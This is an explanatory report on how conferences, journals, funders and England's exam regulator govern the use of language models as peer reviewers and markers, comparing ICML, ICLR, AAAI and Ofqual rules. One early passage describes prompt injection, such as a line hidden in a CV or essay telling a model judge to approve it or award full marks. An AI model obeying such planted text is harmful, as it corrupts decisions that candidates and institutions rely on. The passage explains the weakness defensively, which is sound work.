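# Governing language models as reviewers and graders in institutions

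## How institutions judge work, and where models enter

Universities, exam boards, journals, conferences and research funders mostly decide whether work is good enough by having someone who knows the subject read it. In research this is called peer review, in which other researchers read a paper or a grant application and advise on whether to publish or fund it. In education it is called marking. The judge, meaning whoever or whatever assesses the work, used to be a person for nearly all essays and research papers. Now anyone with access to a large language model ("model" for short), an AI system that reads and writes text, can get a fluent review of a paper or a mark for an essay within minutes. Some reviewers and markers use models with permission, some use them without it, and a few institutions have begun to run models of their own.

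### From submission to decision

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is a good example of peer review because its organisers publish their instructions and helped researchers study the 2026 round. In computer science a conference paper is usually the final publication, so acceptance at a leading conference can count for as much as acceptance by a journal. ICML 2026 received 24,661 submissions from 76,159 authors and had 17,886 reviewers to read them (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*).

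Organisers can reject a paper early for breaking the rules, regardless of what reviewers think of it. This is called a desk rejection. The remaining papers go to reviewers, who bid for the ones they feel able to judge. ICML aimed to give each reviewer five or six papers, and it required research experience equal to a second-year graduate student's, plus two published papers as a main author. Many were reciprocal reviewers, authors who must review other people's submissions as a condition of submitting their own.

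ICML reviewers had four weeks to complete their review forms. They described each paper's strengths and weaknesses in prose, rated its soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4, and gave an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Authors could then reply, and reviewers could respond, before anyone made a decision.

The area chair oversees the reviewers of a paper and recommends a decision. ICML expected area chairs to secure at least three good reviews for each paper, run the discussion and write a "meta-review" explaining their recommendation. It also told them to consider what the reviews say and not just the average score, so the text of a review can sway the outcome on its own. Senior area chairs compare decisions across area chairs, and the programme chairs make the final decisions. ICML 2026 accepted 26.6% of submissions.

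### From script to grade

In England, students sit GCSE exams at about 16 and A levels at about 18. Independent exam boards, regulated by Ofqual, mark the scripts. Examiners at one board, AQA, mark more than seven million scripts in a summer period of around 12 weeks, according to its *How exams work*.

Exam boards typically split each script into separate questions. The government guidance *What happens after you have taken your exams or assessments* (2026) explains that an examiner marks many students' answers to the same question without knowing who the students are. The examiner works from a mark scheme, which sets out what earns marks. Because several examiners may mark one script, one harsh examiner has only a limited effect on any student's mark.

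Boards also test their examiners while they work. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) describes seeding, the usual method for on-screen marking. Senior examiners choose some real answers, agree the right mark for each, and mix these "seeds" at random into an examiner's pile. An examiner who strays far from the agreed mark may have to stop and retrain, and the board may recheck their earlier marking. Peer review has no ready equivalent, since nobody holds an agreed score for a new paper.

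Teachers often mark their own students' coursework. The board then checks a sample from each school and adjusts the marks if they are too strict or too generous, a step called moderation.

Exam boards convert marks into grades by setting grade boundaries after marking. Schools Week's *Inside the exams factory* describes how a panel starts from statistics, such as how well this year's students did in earlier exams, and then compares scripts near the proposed boundary with scripts from previous years. This matters for any new kind of marker, because boards could in principle adjust the boundaries to correct for one who was two marks too generous to everybody, but not for one who was generous to some students and harsh to others.

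JCQ's *Post-Results Services, Summer 2026* (2026) sets out for the boards the three stages open to students who think their result is wrong: a review of results, an appeal, and a review of procedures by Ofqual. Willingdon School's *Post-Results Services*, a summary for its students, states that reviewers in the first stage "will not re-mark the script" and will only correct errors in the original marking. Marks can go down as well as up. At the last stage, Ofqual checks whether the board followed the rules but does not itself change the grade, according to the guidance *What to do if you think there is a mistake in your results* (2026).

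### What makes a decision high-stakes

A high-stakes decision is one that has serious consequences for the person judged and is hard to undo. A final grade meets both conditions, whereas a homework mark meets neither because the teacher can correct it the next week. A-level students got their results on 13 August 2026, and the advisory deadline for universities to hold places open was 3 September, so a student with a wrong grade had three weeks to get it fixed. After that, the student may have to resit the following summer. *Recital 56* of the EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk because they may "determine the educational and professional course of a person's life".

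Publication decisions are somewhat easier to reverse, because researchers can send a rejected paper elsewhere. But that takes months, and Kim and colleagues point out that peer review influences researchers' careers and funding. For a doctoral student about to look for a job, a delay of a few months can determine whether they get one.

### What a model judge takes in and gives out

A model that acts as a judge needs the work, instructions, and usually a rubric, which is a set of criteria such as a mark scheme or reviewer form. It returns text, a score, or both. The set-up can be very simple. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes giving six OpenAI models 137 papers from a 2017 conference, one at a time, with prompts taken from the conference's reviewer guidelines. Each model returned written reviews and scores from 1 to 5 on nine criteria.

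The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) built an elaborate review system for its 2026 conference, which Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. The software converted each paper to plain text and gave both versions to a model, which examined the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. The model could run code to test the mathematics in the correctness stage and search the web in the significance stage. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The final review was text only, with no score or recommendation.

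In both designs, the work being judged can act on the model as an instruction, a weakness that human judges do not have in the same form. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. He explains that the software joins the institution's instruction and the submitted document into one run of text, and the model predicts what should come next. A database can keep a command separate from a user's data, so that the data never run as a command, but a model has no firm boundary between instructions and the material it is judging.

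An examiner who found "award full marks" scribbled in a margin would know that the student wrote it and why, but a model may not recognize the line as the student's. This is especially awkward in reviewing and marking because the person with the most to gain always writes a large part of what the model reads.

### A ladder of use

"Using AI to review" covers everything from fixing commas to issuing the verdict. It helps to order these uses by how much of the judging the model does.

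| Use | In peer review | In marking | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | The model corrects the grammar of a finished review | The model tidies feedback that a teacher has written | Assistive |
| Understanding the work | The model explains a concept or finds related papers | The model explains an unfamiliar method in an answer | Assistive |
| Suggesting criticisms | The model lists possible weaknesses | The model lists points where an answer may fall short | Delegated |
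| Drafting | The model writes the review | The model writes the feedback | Delegated |
| Scoring | The model sets the recommendation score | The model sets the mark | Delegated |
| Deciding | The model's output accepts or rejects the paper | The model's output becomes the grade | Delegated |

In assistive use, the person still forms the judgement. Delegated judgement begins when the model finds the strengths and weaknesses, drafts the assessment or sets the score. The more permissive of ICML's two 2026 rules for reviewers makes the same distinction. Under it, a reviewer who asks a model for ten possible flaws and keeps three has delegated judgement. The reviewer exercises some judgement in choosing, but may never consider a flaw that the model left out. ICML suggests that reviewers write their summary, criticisms and overall verdict without the model, and return to it only for polishing.

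Even limited uses of a model can change what a review says. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, found that a model asked to polish a review can add new content, especially if the reviewer also uploads the paper or forgets to tell the model to leave the content unchanged. They also simulated a reviewer who notes the main points and has a model with access to the paper write them up. The notes averaged 163 words and the resulting reviews 679, so some of what reads as the reviewer's reasoning is the model's.

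Checking a proof is the hardest case to classify. It is plainly part of a reviewer's job, because ICML's form includes a question about whether the proofs are correct. Asking a model to explain a step counts as understanding the paper, but asking it to find the paper's weaknesses counts as delegation, and a broken step in a proof is about as serious a weakness as a paper can have. Kim and colleagues treat checks of technical correctness as not explicitly covered by ICML's rule. Of the reviewers they surveyed under the permissive rule, 40.7% said they had used a model for such checks.

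*ReviewMap* (Na and Kim, 2026) separates "assessment", which tests a paper against its own claims and the standards of its field, from "calibration", which judges how much the contribution is worth. Proof-checking is assessment, and another competent person can repeat it and should get the same answer, so it suits a machine better than a verdict on importance does. Most review comments also appear to be assessment. When three models sorted 17,654 comments on 500 papers from another large conference, ICLR 2026, they classed 80.5% that way. The true share may be a little higher, because the models labelled more comments as calibration than human readers did on a smaller test set.

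Whether a judgement counts as the reviewer's own or as delegated to the model should probably depend on what the reviewer does after reading the model's report. Suppose the model reports that a step on page six fails. The reviewer can work through that step and agree or disagree, and the judgement is then the reviewer's own. If the model reports no errors, the reviewer has no specific step to check, and a reviewer who then writes that the proofs are correct has delegated the judgement. It would be unfair to compare this with an ideal human reviewer, though. The average confidence score at ICML 2026 was under 3.6 out of 5, and a reviewer who picks 3 on that scale states that they did not carefully check the mathematics.

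### Who is running the model

The same rung on the ladder can mean very different things depending on who put the model there. In covert use, an individual judge uses a model without the institution's knowledge. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 398 reciprocal reviewers broke rules on model use that they had explicitly accepted, and that the conference desk-rejected their 497 submissions. In institutional use, the organisers choose the model, write the instructions and tell people about it. AAAI did this when it gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled model review alongside at least two human ones. Individual use with permission falls between the two, since the institution knows the rule but seldom knows what any particular reviewer did.

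When a reviewer uses a model covertly, nobody else can tell which model it was, what the instruction was or how much of the output ended up in the review, and the author doesn't know there is anything to question. AAAI's organisers, by contrast, kept logs of every stage, and authors whose papers reached the second phase could reply to the model's review. But a fault in AAAI's system could have affected every paper at once, whereas a careless reviewer mishandles only five or six. Covert use carries some of the same risk, because many reviewers may privately use the same popular product and get the same mistake.

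Volume is a large part of why institutions are tempted to use models as reviewers and graders. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and ICML's organisers say generative AI has worsened the flood of papers that add little. AAAI's submissions roughly doubled in a year. Hiemstra (2026), in a social-media post, put submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000. But Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, found a less dramatic picture in submission data from economics. Exam boards instead have to get millions of scripts marked in a fixed summer window.

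### What each party is owed

Institutions owe authors a competent reader and criticism specific enough to act on. ICML's principles also include respect for authors who do not want their papers given to a model at all. For students, institutions must apply the mark scheme correctly and to the same standard for everyone, and provide a way to challenge mistakes. They do not owe either group a lenient result; an exam board, for example, cannot add marks because a student fell just short of a grade boundary.

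Institutions also owe fair treatment to the people who judge work, which is easy to forget when the focus is on catching cheats. Exam boards pay their examiners, but most peer reviewers are unpaid and, as Verma notes, many are early in their careers. Examiners and reviewers need a manageable workload and rules they can follow; some of the ICML reviewers who admitted to questionable uses of language models said they had not known which uses were allowed. They also need protection from false accusation. Saha and colleagues calculate that at a conference with 75,000 reviews, software that wrongly flags one honest review in a thousand would produce 75 wrongful accusations.

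Readers of a paper, hiring committees, university admissions offices and employers also rely on the result, though they take no part in producing it. They need validity, the degree to which a mark or an acceptance reflects the knowledge or quality it is meant to measure, but they are the worst placed to notice if it declines. ICML publishes the reviews of accepted papers, so a determined reader can at least read the reasoning. An employer looking at an A-level certificate sees only a letter grade and has no right to appeal it.

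## What conferences, journals and funders allow reviewers to do

Rules on using language models in reviewing tend to require reviewers to form their own judgement, answer for what they submit, and keep the paper out of tools that might leak it. Kim and colleagues found these three requirements throughout the 2025 and 2026 policies they compared, most of them from computer science conferences. The policies otherwise differ, so someone who reviews for several venues in a year may be barred from polishing reviews with a model at one, required to declare it at another, and free to do it at a third.

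### Four kinds of rule

The simplest rule is a total ban. The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) told reviewers for its 2026 round, whose reviews were due on 12 January 2026, not to use models "in any part of the reviewing process". A shorter CVPR page says that this includes translating and paraphrasing, which is hard on reviewers who think in another language, but it permits background research on public concepts. The International Symposium on Computer Architecture also bans all assistance, under its *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools*. Some journals are just as strict. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) lists the rules in force at 30 September 2026, including one at *Contemporary Accounting Research* that bars reviewers from using a model even to improve the language of a finished report.

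Many other bodies let reviewers use models only as an aid. The *Reviewer Guidelines* of the 2026 International Conference on Artificial Neural Networks (ICANN) are typical. They let reviewers use a model to understand technical material or tidy their grammar, but not to evaluate the paper. The publisher Elsevier updated its policy for journals in 2026. *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026) explains that under this policy, reviewers may use a private tool to improve the wording and structure of a report they have written, or to run a general literature search. They may not paste in any part of the manuscript, even if the tool is private. They must declare any use beyond checking spelling, grammar or punctuation.

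ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for computational linguistics conferences, allows reviewers to use a model to paraphrase their text but not to write the first draft, according to Lu and colleagues. Kim and colleagues add that it permits tools that help check proofs, a use that many assistive rules do not mention. The service last revised its *ARR Reviewer Guidelines* for the October 2026 review cycle.

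For its 2026 conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) let reviewers use language models, but asked them to disclose any use and held them responsible for the result. It did not forbid reviewers from generating a whole review, but warned that they would be responsible for any falsehoods in it and any breach of confidentiality. ICLR (2025) restated both duties on 19 November 2025, after many complaints about poor reviews that models had apparently written.

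Some venues run the model themselves. AAAI will continue its pilot of supplementary model reviews for the 2027 conference, and people will still make every decision. In 2026, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) offered reviewers an assistant instead of finished reviews. It randomly assigned volunteers, paper by paper, to review without help, with an open-ended chat or with a more structured one. Both the reviewer and the paper's authors had to consent, and the conference logged every exchange with identities removed. Outside the experiment, NeurIPS told reviewers not to share anything about submissions with "unsanctioned LLMs", so whether a reviewer may use a model depends on whether the conference has approved it.

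| Body | Kind of rule | May the paper go into a model? | May a model polish the review? | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR 2026 | Total ban | No | No | Covers offline models too |
| *Contemporary Accounting Research*, 2026 | Total ban | No | No | Covers finished reports |
| Elsevier, 2026 | Assistive use only | No | Yes, if the text holds nothing confidential | Private tools only |
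| ACL Rolling Review 2026 | Assistive use only | Only if the tool preserves privacy | Yes | The reviewer writes the first draft |
| ICML 2026, permissive policy | Assistive use only | Yes, if the tool is "privacy-compliant" | Yes | The authors must allow it |
| ICLR 2026 | Open use with disclosure | Only if it stays confidential | Yes | The reviewer declares every use |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Model run by the venue | Only into the venue's own tool | Not with an outside tool | Reviewer and authors consent |

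### How ICML ran two rules at once

ICML banned reviewers from using models in 2025. For 2026, its chairs concluded that any single rule would alienate a large part of the field, so they wrote two and let people choose. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2025) describes the two surveys behind that decision. The chairs first wrote to 1,100 past reviewers and got 150 answers. Several respondents asked why a complete ban was not among the options, so the chairs sent a second survey with that option to another 500 people, of whom 74 replied. About 40% of them said that, as reviewers, they strongly preferred a ban, and about 30% strongly preferred permission.

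Under ICML's conservative policy, reviewers could not use a model at any stage. ICML excused only inadvertent use, such as through a search engine or grammar checker with a model inside it. Under the permissive policy, reviewers could give a model the paper, ask it to clarify passages or background concepts, have it look for related work, and use it to polish the final text. They could not ask it for a summary, key points, strengths and weaknesses, an outline, questions for the authors or a full review.

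The ban on summaries is surprising, because Agarwal and colleagues report that summarising was the next most popular use after polishing, clarifying concepts and searching for related work. They banned it because it conflicted with their aim of keeping human assessment at the centre. They allowed polishing more reluctantly. About 70% of respondents said they were likely to use a model for it, and about 40% said that a ban on writing help would hamper them and might make them give up reviewing. But the chairs pointed out that allowing polishing makes some detection software useless for catching anything worse. The ban on summaries also looks easy to get around, since a reviewer who asks a clarifying question about each section in turn will end up with a summary.

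The permissive policy also required a "privacy-compliant" tool, meaning one that does not train on users' data and keeps the data for only a limited time. Business subscriptions, consumer subscriptions with training switched off, and models hosted by the reviewer all qualified. ICML called this definition an oversimplification. It sets no maximum retention period, for example, and reviewers have to trust the provider's account of what happens to the data.

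Authors then chose whether to require the conservative policy for their papers or allow the permissive one. If they required the conservative policy, any author of the paper who was also a reviewer had to be willing to work without a model. The survey of 74 volunteers was evidently a poor guide to what authors would choose. About half of respondents had said they would require the conservative policy, even when reminded of that condition, but Kim and colleagues report that authors required it for only 7,041 of 23,918 main-track papers (29.4%).

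Reviewers were more relaxed than the surveys had suggested. Of the 16,824 reviewers the conference asked, 16.2% preferred the conservative policy, 33.9% preferred the permissive one and 49.9% would accept either. The organisers gave each reviewer a single policy for all their papers, so nobody had to remember which policy applied to which paper. Papers that required the conservative policy went only to reviewers working under it, while the rest could go to reviewers in either group. Of all reviewers, 63% worked under the conservative policy, most of whom had said they would accept either.

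That flexible middle group made the scheme workable. Without it, finding enough reviewers would have been much harder, because nearly three in ten papers needed reviewers from a group that only one in six reviewers had asked to join. The middle group also allowed the organisers to assign some papers and reviewers at random, and the choice of policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions.

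ICML kept each reviewer's policy private, so authors who allowed the permissive policy could not tell which of their reviews came from people with permission to use a model. Reviewers had to affirm in the review form that they had followed their assigned policy, but area chairs received no specific guidance on models, according to Kim and colleagues. Authors who had insisted on reviewers without models therefore had no assurance that the area chair who weighed those reviews and recommended a decision would also avoid using them.

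### Grant funders

Since 2023, large funders have restricted or discouraged reviewers' use of generative AI. In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) barred its reviewers from using it to analyse applications or write critiques. That December the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a narrower rule, which bars reviewers from uploading any part of a proposal to a tool the agency has not approved. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings together Britain's public research councils, told its assessors in September 2024 not to use generative tools in assessment. The European Commission's guidelines of March 2024 advise researchers to avoid substantial use of such tools in reviewing papers or proposals. These terms may have changed since they were announced, so a grant reviewer should check the version that applies to the current call.

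Funders have a better reason than conferences to worry about leaks. A grant application describes work that nobody has done yet, so a rival who sees it could do the work first. Many conference papers are already public by the time reviewers read them. NeurIPS, for instance, lets authors post a preprint under their own names while the paper is under review. Uploading such a paper to a language model may still break the rules, but it reveals little that isn't already public.

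### What each reason can justify

Most policies give several reasons together, and it is worth pulling them apart because they support different rules.

Confidentiality is the most common reason for restricting reviewers' use of language models. One worry is that a company will train future models on the text reviewers upload. CVPR gives this as one of its two reasons, noting that online chatbots collect conversations to improve their models. Another worry, raised by ISCA, is that reviewers are supposed to destroy papers when they finish, and can hardly do so once a copy is on someone else's server. As ISCA also notes, a draft review can reveal what is in the paper even if the reviewer never uploads the paper itself.

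This last point makes Elsevier's rule hard to apply. Panda tells reviewers that they may use a model to improve their report if they share no text, data, figures or findings from the manuscript. But useful reports usually discuss the manuscript's findings. A reviewer who asks a model to polish a sentence saying that the effect in the third experiment vanishes after controlling for age has disclosed one. Reviewers who take the rule literally can use a model only on the vaguest parts of their reports, which probably need the least polishing.

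Confidentiality justifies keeping papers out of public chatbots and allowing only tools that the venue controls or that run privately. It does not justify a total ban, because a reviewer can run a model on their own computer, where the text never leaves the machine, nobody trains on it, and deleting the file destroys the copy. ISCA objects to "non-confidential" tools but forbids all of them, including private models. Organisers cannot see which tool a reviewer used, which could be a reason to ban them all, but they also cannot see whether a reviewer used any tool, so a total ban is not much easier to police. Agarwal and colleagues concede that they cannot realistically enforce the privacy condition, and they rely on trust, as conferences always have for confidentiality.

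Using a private model does not satisfy the demand for human judgement. CVPR evidently saw this, because its other reason, that comments must come from the reviewer's own opinions, explicitly mentions "an offline system". This reason supports assistive-use rules, since it rules out asking a model for weaknesses but not using one to fix the grammar of a weakness that the reviewer found. A ban on polishing as well needs the further argument that reviewers will not stop at polishing. Some respondents to the survey by Kim and colleagues made this argument, calling permitted uses a "slippery slope".

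ICML reviewers who avoided models did so for different reasons. Of those who explained why, 11.8% held that reviewing belongs to peers however capable models become, so no test result could resolve their objection. Others distrusted the models' output, an objection that depends on how well models perform.

Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, referee finance papers from that year's conferences, then checked which of 276 papers appeared in the three leading finance journals within two years. The model's scores for correctness and clarity predicted publication, but its scores for originality and significance did not. They conclude that journals can use a model for technical checks but should leave the judgement of a paper's contribution to people.

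The finding is useful, but it does not support the whole conclusion. Only 18 of the 276 papers reached those journals, which is a very small sample for showing that a score contains no information. In a repeat of the test with GPT-5, released in August 2025, the estimated effect of the significance score was more than half that of the correctness score, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Both models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and an editor's decision to publish is only indirect evidence that a paper is correct. The results suggest that models could already judge technical quality to some extent, which is a reason to keep the check, but they do not prove that models cannot judge importance.

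Concern for accuracy, taken alone, supports conditional use of models rather than a ban or unrestricted use. Models invent references and misread papers, so ICLR holds reviewers responsible for any falsehoods, and the *Journal of Finance*, according to a summary by Lu and colleagues, lets a model help draft a report if the referee checks its facts. Accuracy is also the only reason for restricting models that can become a reason to use them, if they catch errors that tired reviewers miss. *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal, already runs conditionally accepted papers through an AI tool that looks for technical problems and unclear writing, but requires its referees to form their own evaluation. Keeping a model private does not make it more accurate, and a private model may well be less accurate if it has to be small enough to run on a laptop.

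Fairness to authors is the best argument for letting them choose whether models are used in reviewing their papers. ICML describes its permissive policy as allowing models in reviewing "as long as authors consent", and NeurIPS asked authors to opt in to its experiment. At ICLR in 2026, reviewers decided, and authors found out afterwards, if at all. Fairness also includes equal treatment. If models make reviewers more lenient, papers whose reviewers use them have an advantage over papers whose reviewers don't, and that matters even if all the authors agreed to the arrangement. ICML reserved the right to compare scores under its two policies and to compensate for any systematic gap. A venue that runs one model on every submission avoids the problem more directly. Reviewers who use a model privately make it slightly worse, since neither the authors nor the chairs know which model it is.

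### Uses that fell between the lines

The ICML rules list activities, and the largest gap in the list is checking correctness, where the line between explanation and assessment can depend on phrasing. "Why does this step follow?" asks for an explanation, while "Does this step follow?" asks for a verdict. A model can easily give the same answer to both, and that answer directly affects the soundness rating on the review form. The 2027 conference on Quantum Information Processing (QIP) avoids this problem in its *Policy for AI in Reviewing*, which allows reviewers to rely on a model's analysis if they verify it independently and still evaluate the submission themselves. For proofs, this works better than a rule that depends on the wording of a prompt.

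It is less clear whether reviewers may have a model expand their notes into prose. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.8% of reviewers under the permissive policy said they had used a model this way. The policy forbids having a model write the review but permits having it polish one, and expanding bullet points falls somewhere between the two. ICML's suggested workflow does little to clarify this, because it lets reviewers write their summary "possibly as bullets" before the model polishes the review. A reviewer could reasonably take this as permission to have the model expand the bullets, although the same passage warns about embellishments.

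The ACL Rolling Review rule is clearer. Reviewers may not let a model write the first draft, and turning notes into the first full text counts as doing so. This seems right for criticisms. A note reading "baselines weak" doesn't specify which baselines are weak, why, or how much it matters, so a model that supplies those details has done the reasoning. If the note already contains them, expanding it only changes the style, and the reviewer could submit the note as it is.

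Among reviewers under the permissive policy, 15.3% reported using a model to understand, evaluate or respond to rebuttals, the authors' replies to reviews. These are three separate tasks. Using a model to explain an unfamiliar term in a rebuttal or to fix the grammar of an answer is clearly assistance. Deciding whether the rebuttal meets the objection is judgement, and a reviewer who needs a model to decide this may not have understood their own objection. ICML applies each reviewer's policy to discussing papers as well as reviewing them, so the ban on delegated judgement should cover rebuttals even though none of its examples mentions them. The form also asks reviewers to explain at the end whether the rebuttal changed their evaluation.

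### What changes in 2027

ICLR has changed its rules the most, replacing open use with "limited and responsible" use for 2027. Under its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, anyone who generates or edits part of a review with a model must also submit their own initial assessment and their exchanges with the model. Authors will not see this material, but senior area chairs and programme chairs may. The policy treats it as misrepresentation to use a model to write the "original" assessment, or to submit a final review that differs substantially from that assessment. It suggests that reviewers consider submitting their own text without using a model.

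This approach handles expanded notes much better than a list of activities does, because the chairs can compare the notes with the review and see which criticisms are only in the review. But it works only on reviewers who admit to using a model, and it gives them extra paperwork that a dishonest colleague can avoid by leaving the box empty.

Other 2027 venues have made smaller changes. QIP will ask reviewers to state the nature and extent of their use of language models in a field that the programme committee can read and consider when discussing the paper. The *Reviewer Guidelines* of the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS) begin their rule with the strict confidentiality of submissions. AAAI is revising its review system in light of the 2026 pilot, so its authors can expect a review from a model whatever their human reviewers do.

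## What exam regulators, schools and universities allow markers to do

Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, has one main rule on language models: a model may not be the sole marker of a student's work in a regulated qualification. Ofqual sets the terms for every exam board offering GCSEs and A levels in England, so students taking them cannot choose a board with different rules, whereas an author who dislikes one conference's rule on models can submit to another.

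### England's rule and the reasons for it

Ofqual announced the rule in September 2023, in a letter to the exam boards and other awarding bodies. Ofqual did not need new regulations, because the existing ones already defined an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* (2023), a notice from one of those bodies, quotes this definition and concludes that a model working alone cannot be an assessor. The notice also tells colleges that the rule covers work they mark themselves, including assessments they designed, so a tutor who lets a chatbot alone set the marks breaks it.

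In a policy paper the following April, Ofqual (2024) gave two reasons for the rule. Its regulations require human judgement in marking, and it wanted to be cautious because models might be biased or inaccurate and it would be hard to see how they reached their marks. Awarding bodies in England issue about 11 million certificates a year, and Ofqual did not want them to try out unproven technology at that scale.

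Evidence that a model marks accurately and fairly would address the second of these two reasons but not the first, since even a perfect model isn't a person. In practice, though, the evidence probably matters more than the definition, because Ofqual seems to regard the definition as something it could change. It wrote in 2024 that it might "add, remove or amend our rules", and that it would need more evidence before it could accept AI as a sole marker.

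The rule allows other kinds of machine marking. Ofqual distinguishes AI from software that only applies a marking grid set by experts, such as a program that gives one mark to everyone who wrote "oxygen". Boards may also use AI to check their examiners. Tes' *Exams* reports that AQA planned to try this in summer 2024.

In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper Ofqual published on 14 January 2026, Williamson considers whether AI could ever be the main marker. Williamson sees promise in using AI to check and train examiners, but concludes that current evidence does not support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications. Williamson also argues that no current AI system exercises academic judgement, because this involves thinking about what the student was thinking. On this view, a model only "reckons", or calculates a likely mark.

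That argument applies to some questions much more than to others, as Williamson's own account of marking shows. For a one-word answer, senior examiners do nearly all the judging when they write the question and the mark scheme, whereas an essay needs a great deal of judgement from its marker. If judgement were the only concern, Ofqual could let models mark the one-word answers but not the essays, yet its rule doesn't distinguish between them.

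The working paper also contains an ambiguity that Ofqual will eventually have to settle. In most places Williamson writes that AI cannot be the "sole" means of determining a mark, but one passage rules out AI as "a sole or primary marker". If a model marks every script and an examiner reviews one in ten, the model is the sole marker of the other nine, which both wordings forbid. If an examiner glances at every mark and approves it, the model is no longer the sole marker but is plainly still the primary one, so only the second wording forbids it. Williamson calls the type and degree of human involvement needed a "key regulatory question" and leaves it open.

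Ofqual replaced its 2024 policy on 16 July 2026 with a new text, which has one part on how awarding bodies may use AI and another on how students' use affects assessment. BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from an association of teachers of deaf children, includes the assurance that "our regulatory approach remains the same", so the ban on sole marking by AI still stands. The changes are mostly in emphasis. The 2024 policy listed "enabling innovation" last among its five objectives. Ofqual has kept all five, but its summary of the new text begins with a promise to enable "safe AI driven innovation and growth", before covering proportionate regulation and managing risk.

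RM's *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* welcomes the update, but notes that some countries want AI marking sooner than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow. RM has a commercial interest in the matter because it sells assessment software and is adding AI marking to it.

### Four kinds of marking system

"AI marking" can refer to very different machines. Williamson compares four of them.

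The oldest kind of marking engine is feature-based. Its designers choose features of an answer that a computer can measure, such as its length or the complexity of its vocabulary, and may end up with more than a thousand. They then calculate how much weight to give each feature so that the engine reproduces, as closely as possible, the marks that people gave to a set of answers. In a simple version, the engine marks a new answer by measuring its features, multiplying each by its weight and converting the total into a mark. An expert can follow every step. The designers do have to decide whether to include features, such as word count, that may help predict examiners' marks but earn no credit under any mark scheme.

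A neural network trained on marked scripts learns which features of an answer to use in marking. Training adjusts a huge number of internal values until the network's marks match the examiners' as closely as possible. Even the network's designers cannot readily explain how those values combine to produce a particular mark.

Developers fine-tune a language model, which has already been trained on a large body of general text, by training it further on marked answers. Researchers have often used Google's BERT this way.

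A general model used with a prompt gets no training on marked scripts. Someone gives it the mark scheme and the student's answer, perhaps with a few marked examples, and asks for a mark. Teachers do the same when they mark with an ordinary chatbot.

| System | Can an expert trace how it reached a mark? | Does the same answer always get the same mark? | Does the builder control the training data? |
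|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based engine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neural network trained on marked scripts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuned model | No | Not necessarily | Only the marked scripts |
| General model with a prompt | No | Not necessarily | No |

Williamson also says that the first three systems can learn bias from the human marks used to train them, while the general model cannot because it never trained on any. This seems too generous to the general model, since its training text may well include essays with teachers' comments and grades. Any marked examples in the prompt also come from human markers.

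Poor repeatability is awkward for an exam board. A general model might give an essay 14 marks on Monday and 16 on Tuesday, even when its randomness setting is zero. The provider may also update the model without notice, possibly during the marking season. But human examiners are inconsistent too, and repeatability isn't the same as fairness. Williamson cites the assessment researcher Paul Newton's argument that the public tolerates random error more readily than bias, because random error favours nobody. By that standard, an engine that undermarks every short but excellent answer is worse than a model whose marks vary randomly by one in either direction. The engine's errors would at least be easier to find, because they would be consistent.

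Exam boards in England have a particular reason to be interested in the general model, because it can start with only the mark scheme. They write new questions for each exam and almost never try them out on students first, so when marking begins they have no marked answers on which to train the other three systems. In the research Williamson reviews, which goes up to 2025, essay-marking systems built for one question tended to outperform general ones, but models have improved a great deal since.

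Most students also write these exams by hand. Software has to turn the scanned page into text before any of the four systems can mark it, and Williamson warns that transcription tools built on language models may "correct" the student's writing. A student could then receive marks for spelling that the software corrected.

Another difficulty is Ofqual's requirement that marking take account of all the admissible evidence in a student's work. An exam board can give an opaque system a whole essay, but it cannot easily show that the system used more than the first half to decide the mark. Human examiners can skim too, but the board can at least ask them about it.

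### Sharing the work with examiners

The most cautious way to combine a machine with an examiner is to have them mark the same answer separately. If their marks are far apart, another examiner looks at the answer. The first examiner never sees the machine's mark, so they cannot be influenced by it.

This arrangement could also help boards monitor their examiners. Boards now test examiners with pre-marked "seeds", which are only a small selection of scripts. A machine could provide a comparison for every script, but its mark would carry less authority than a seed's because no senior examiners have agreed on it. If the machine were too harsh on an unusual style of writing, it would flag the examiners who marked that style correctly.

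Parallel marking might improve quality, but it doesn't save examiners time. Having a machine mark first and an examiner properly review every answer doesn't save time either, and Williamson's verdict on it is "No efficiency gain". Saving time requires leaving some answers without a human marker.

An exam board could let a language model mark most answers and send only the difficult ones to people. Two students sitting the same exam would then be judged by slightly different standards, which is hard to defend to the one who did worse. The board could instead check only a sample of the model's marks, but it would need to decide in advance what to do if the sample included a bad mark that nobody could explain. Re-marking every script by hand would be the safe response, but there may not be enough examiners or time to do it before results day.

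A third possibility is to divide the criteria, so that the machine marks grammar, for example, and the examiner marks the argument. Williamson is concerned about double-crediting, because a clearly written essay might earn marks for clarity from the machine and again from an examiner who finds the argument easy to follow.

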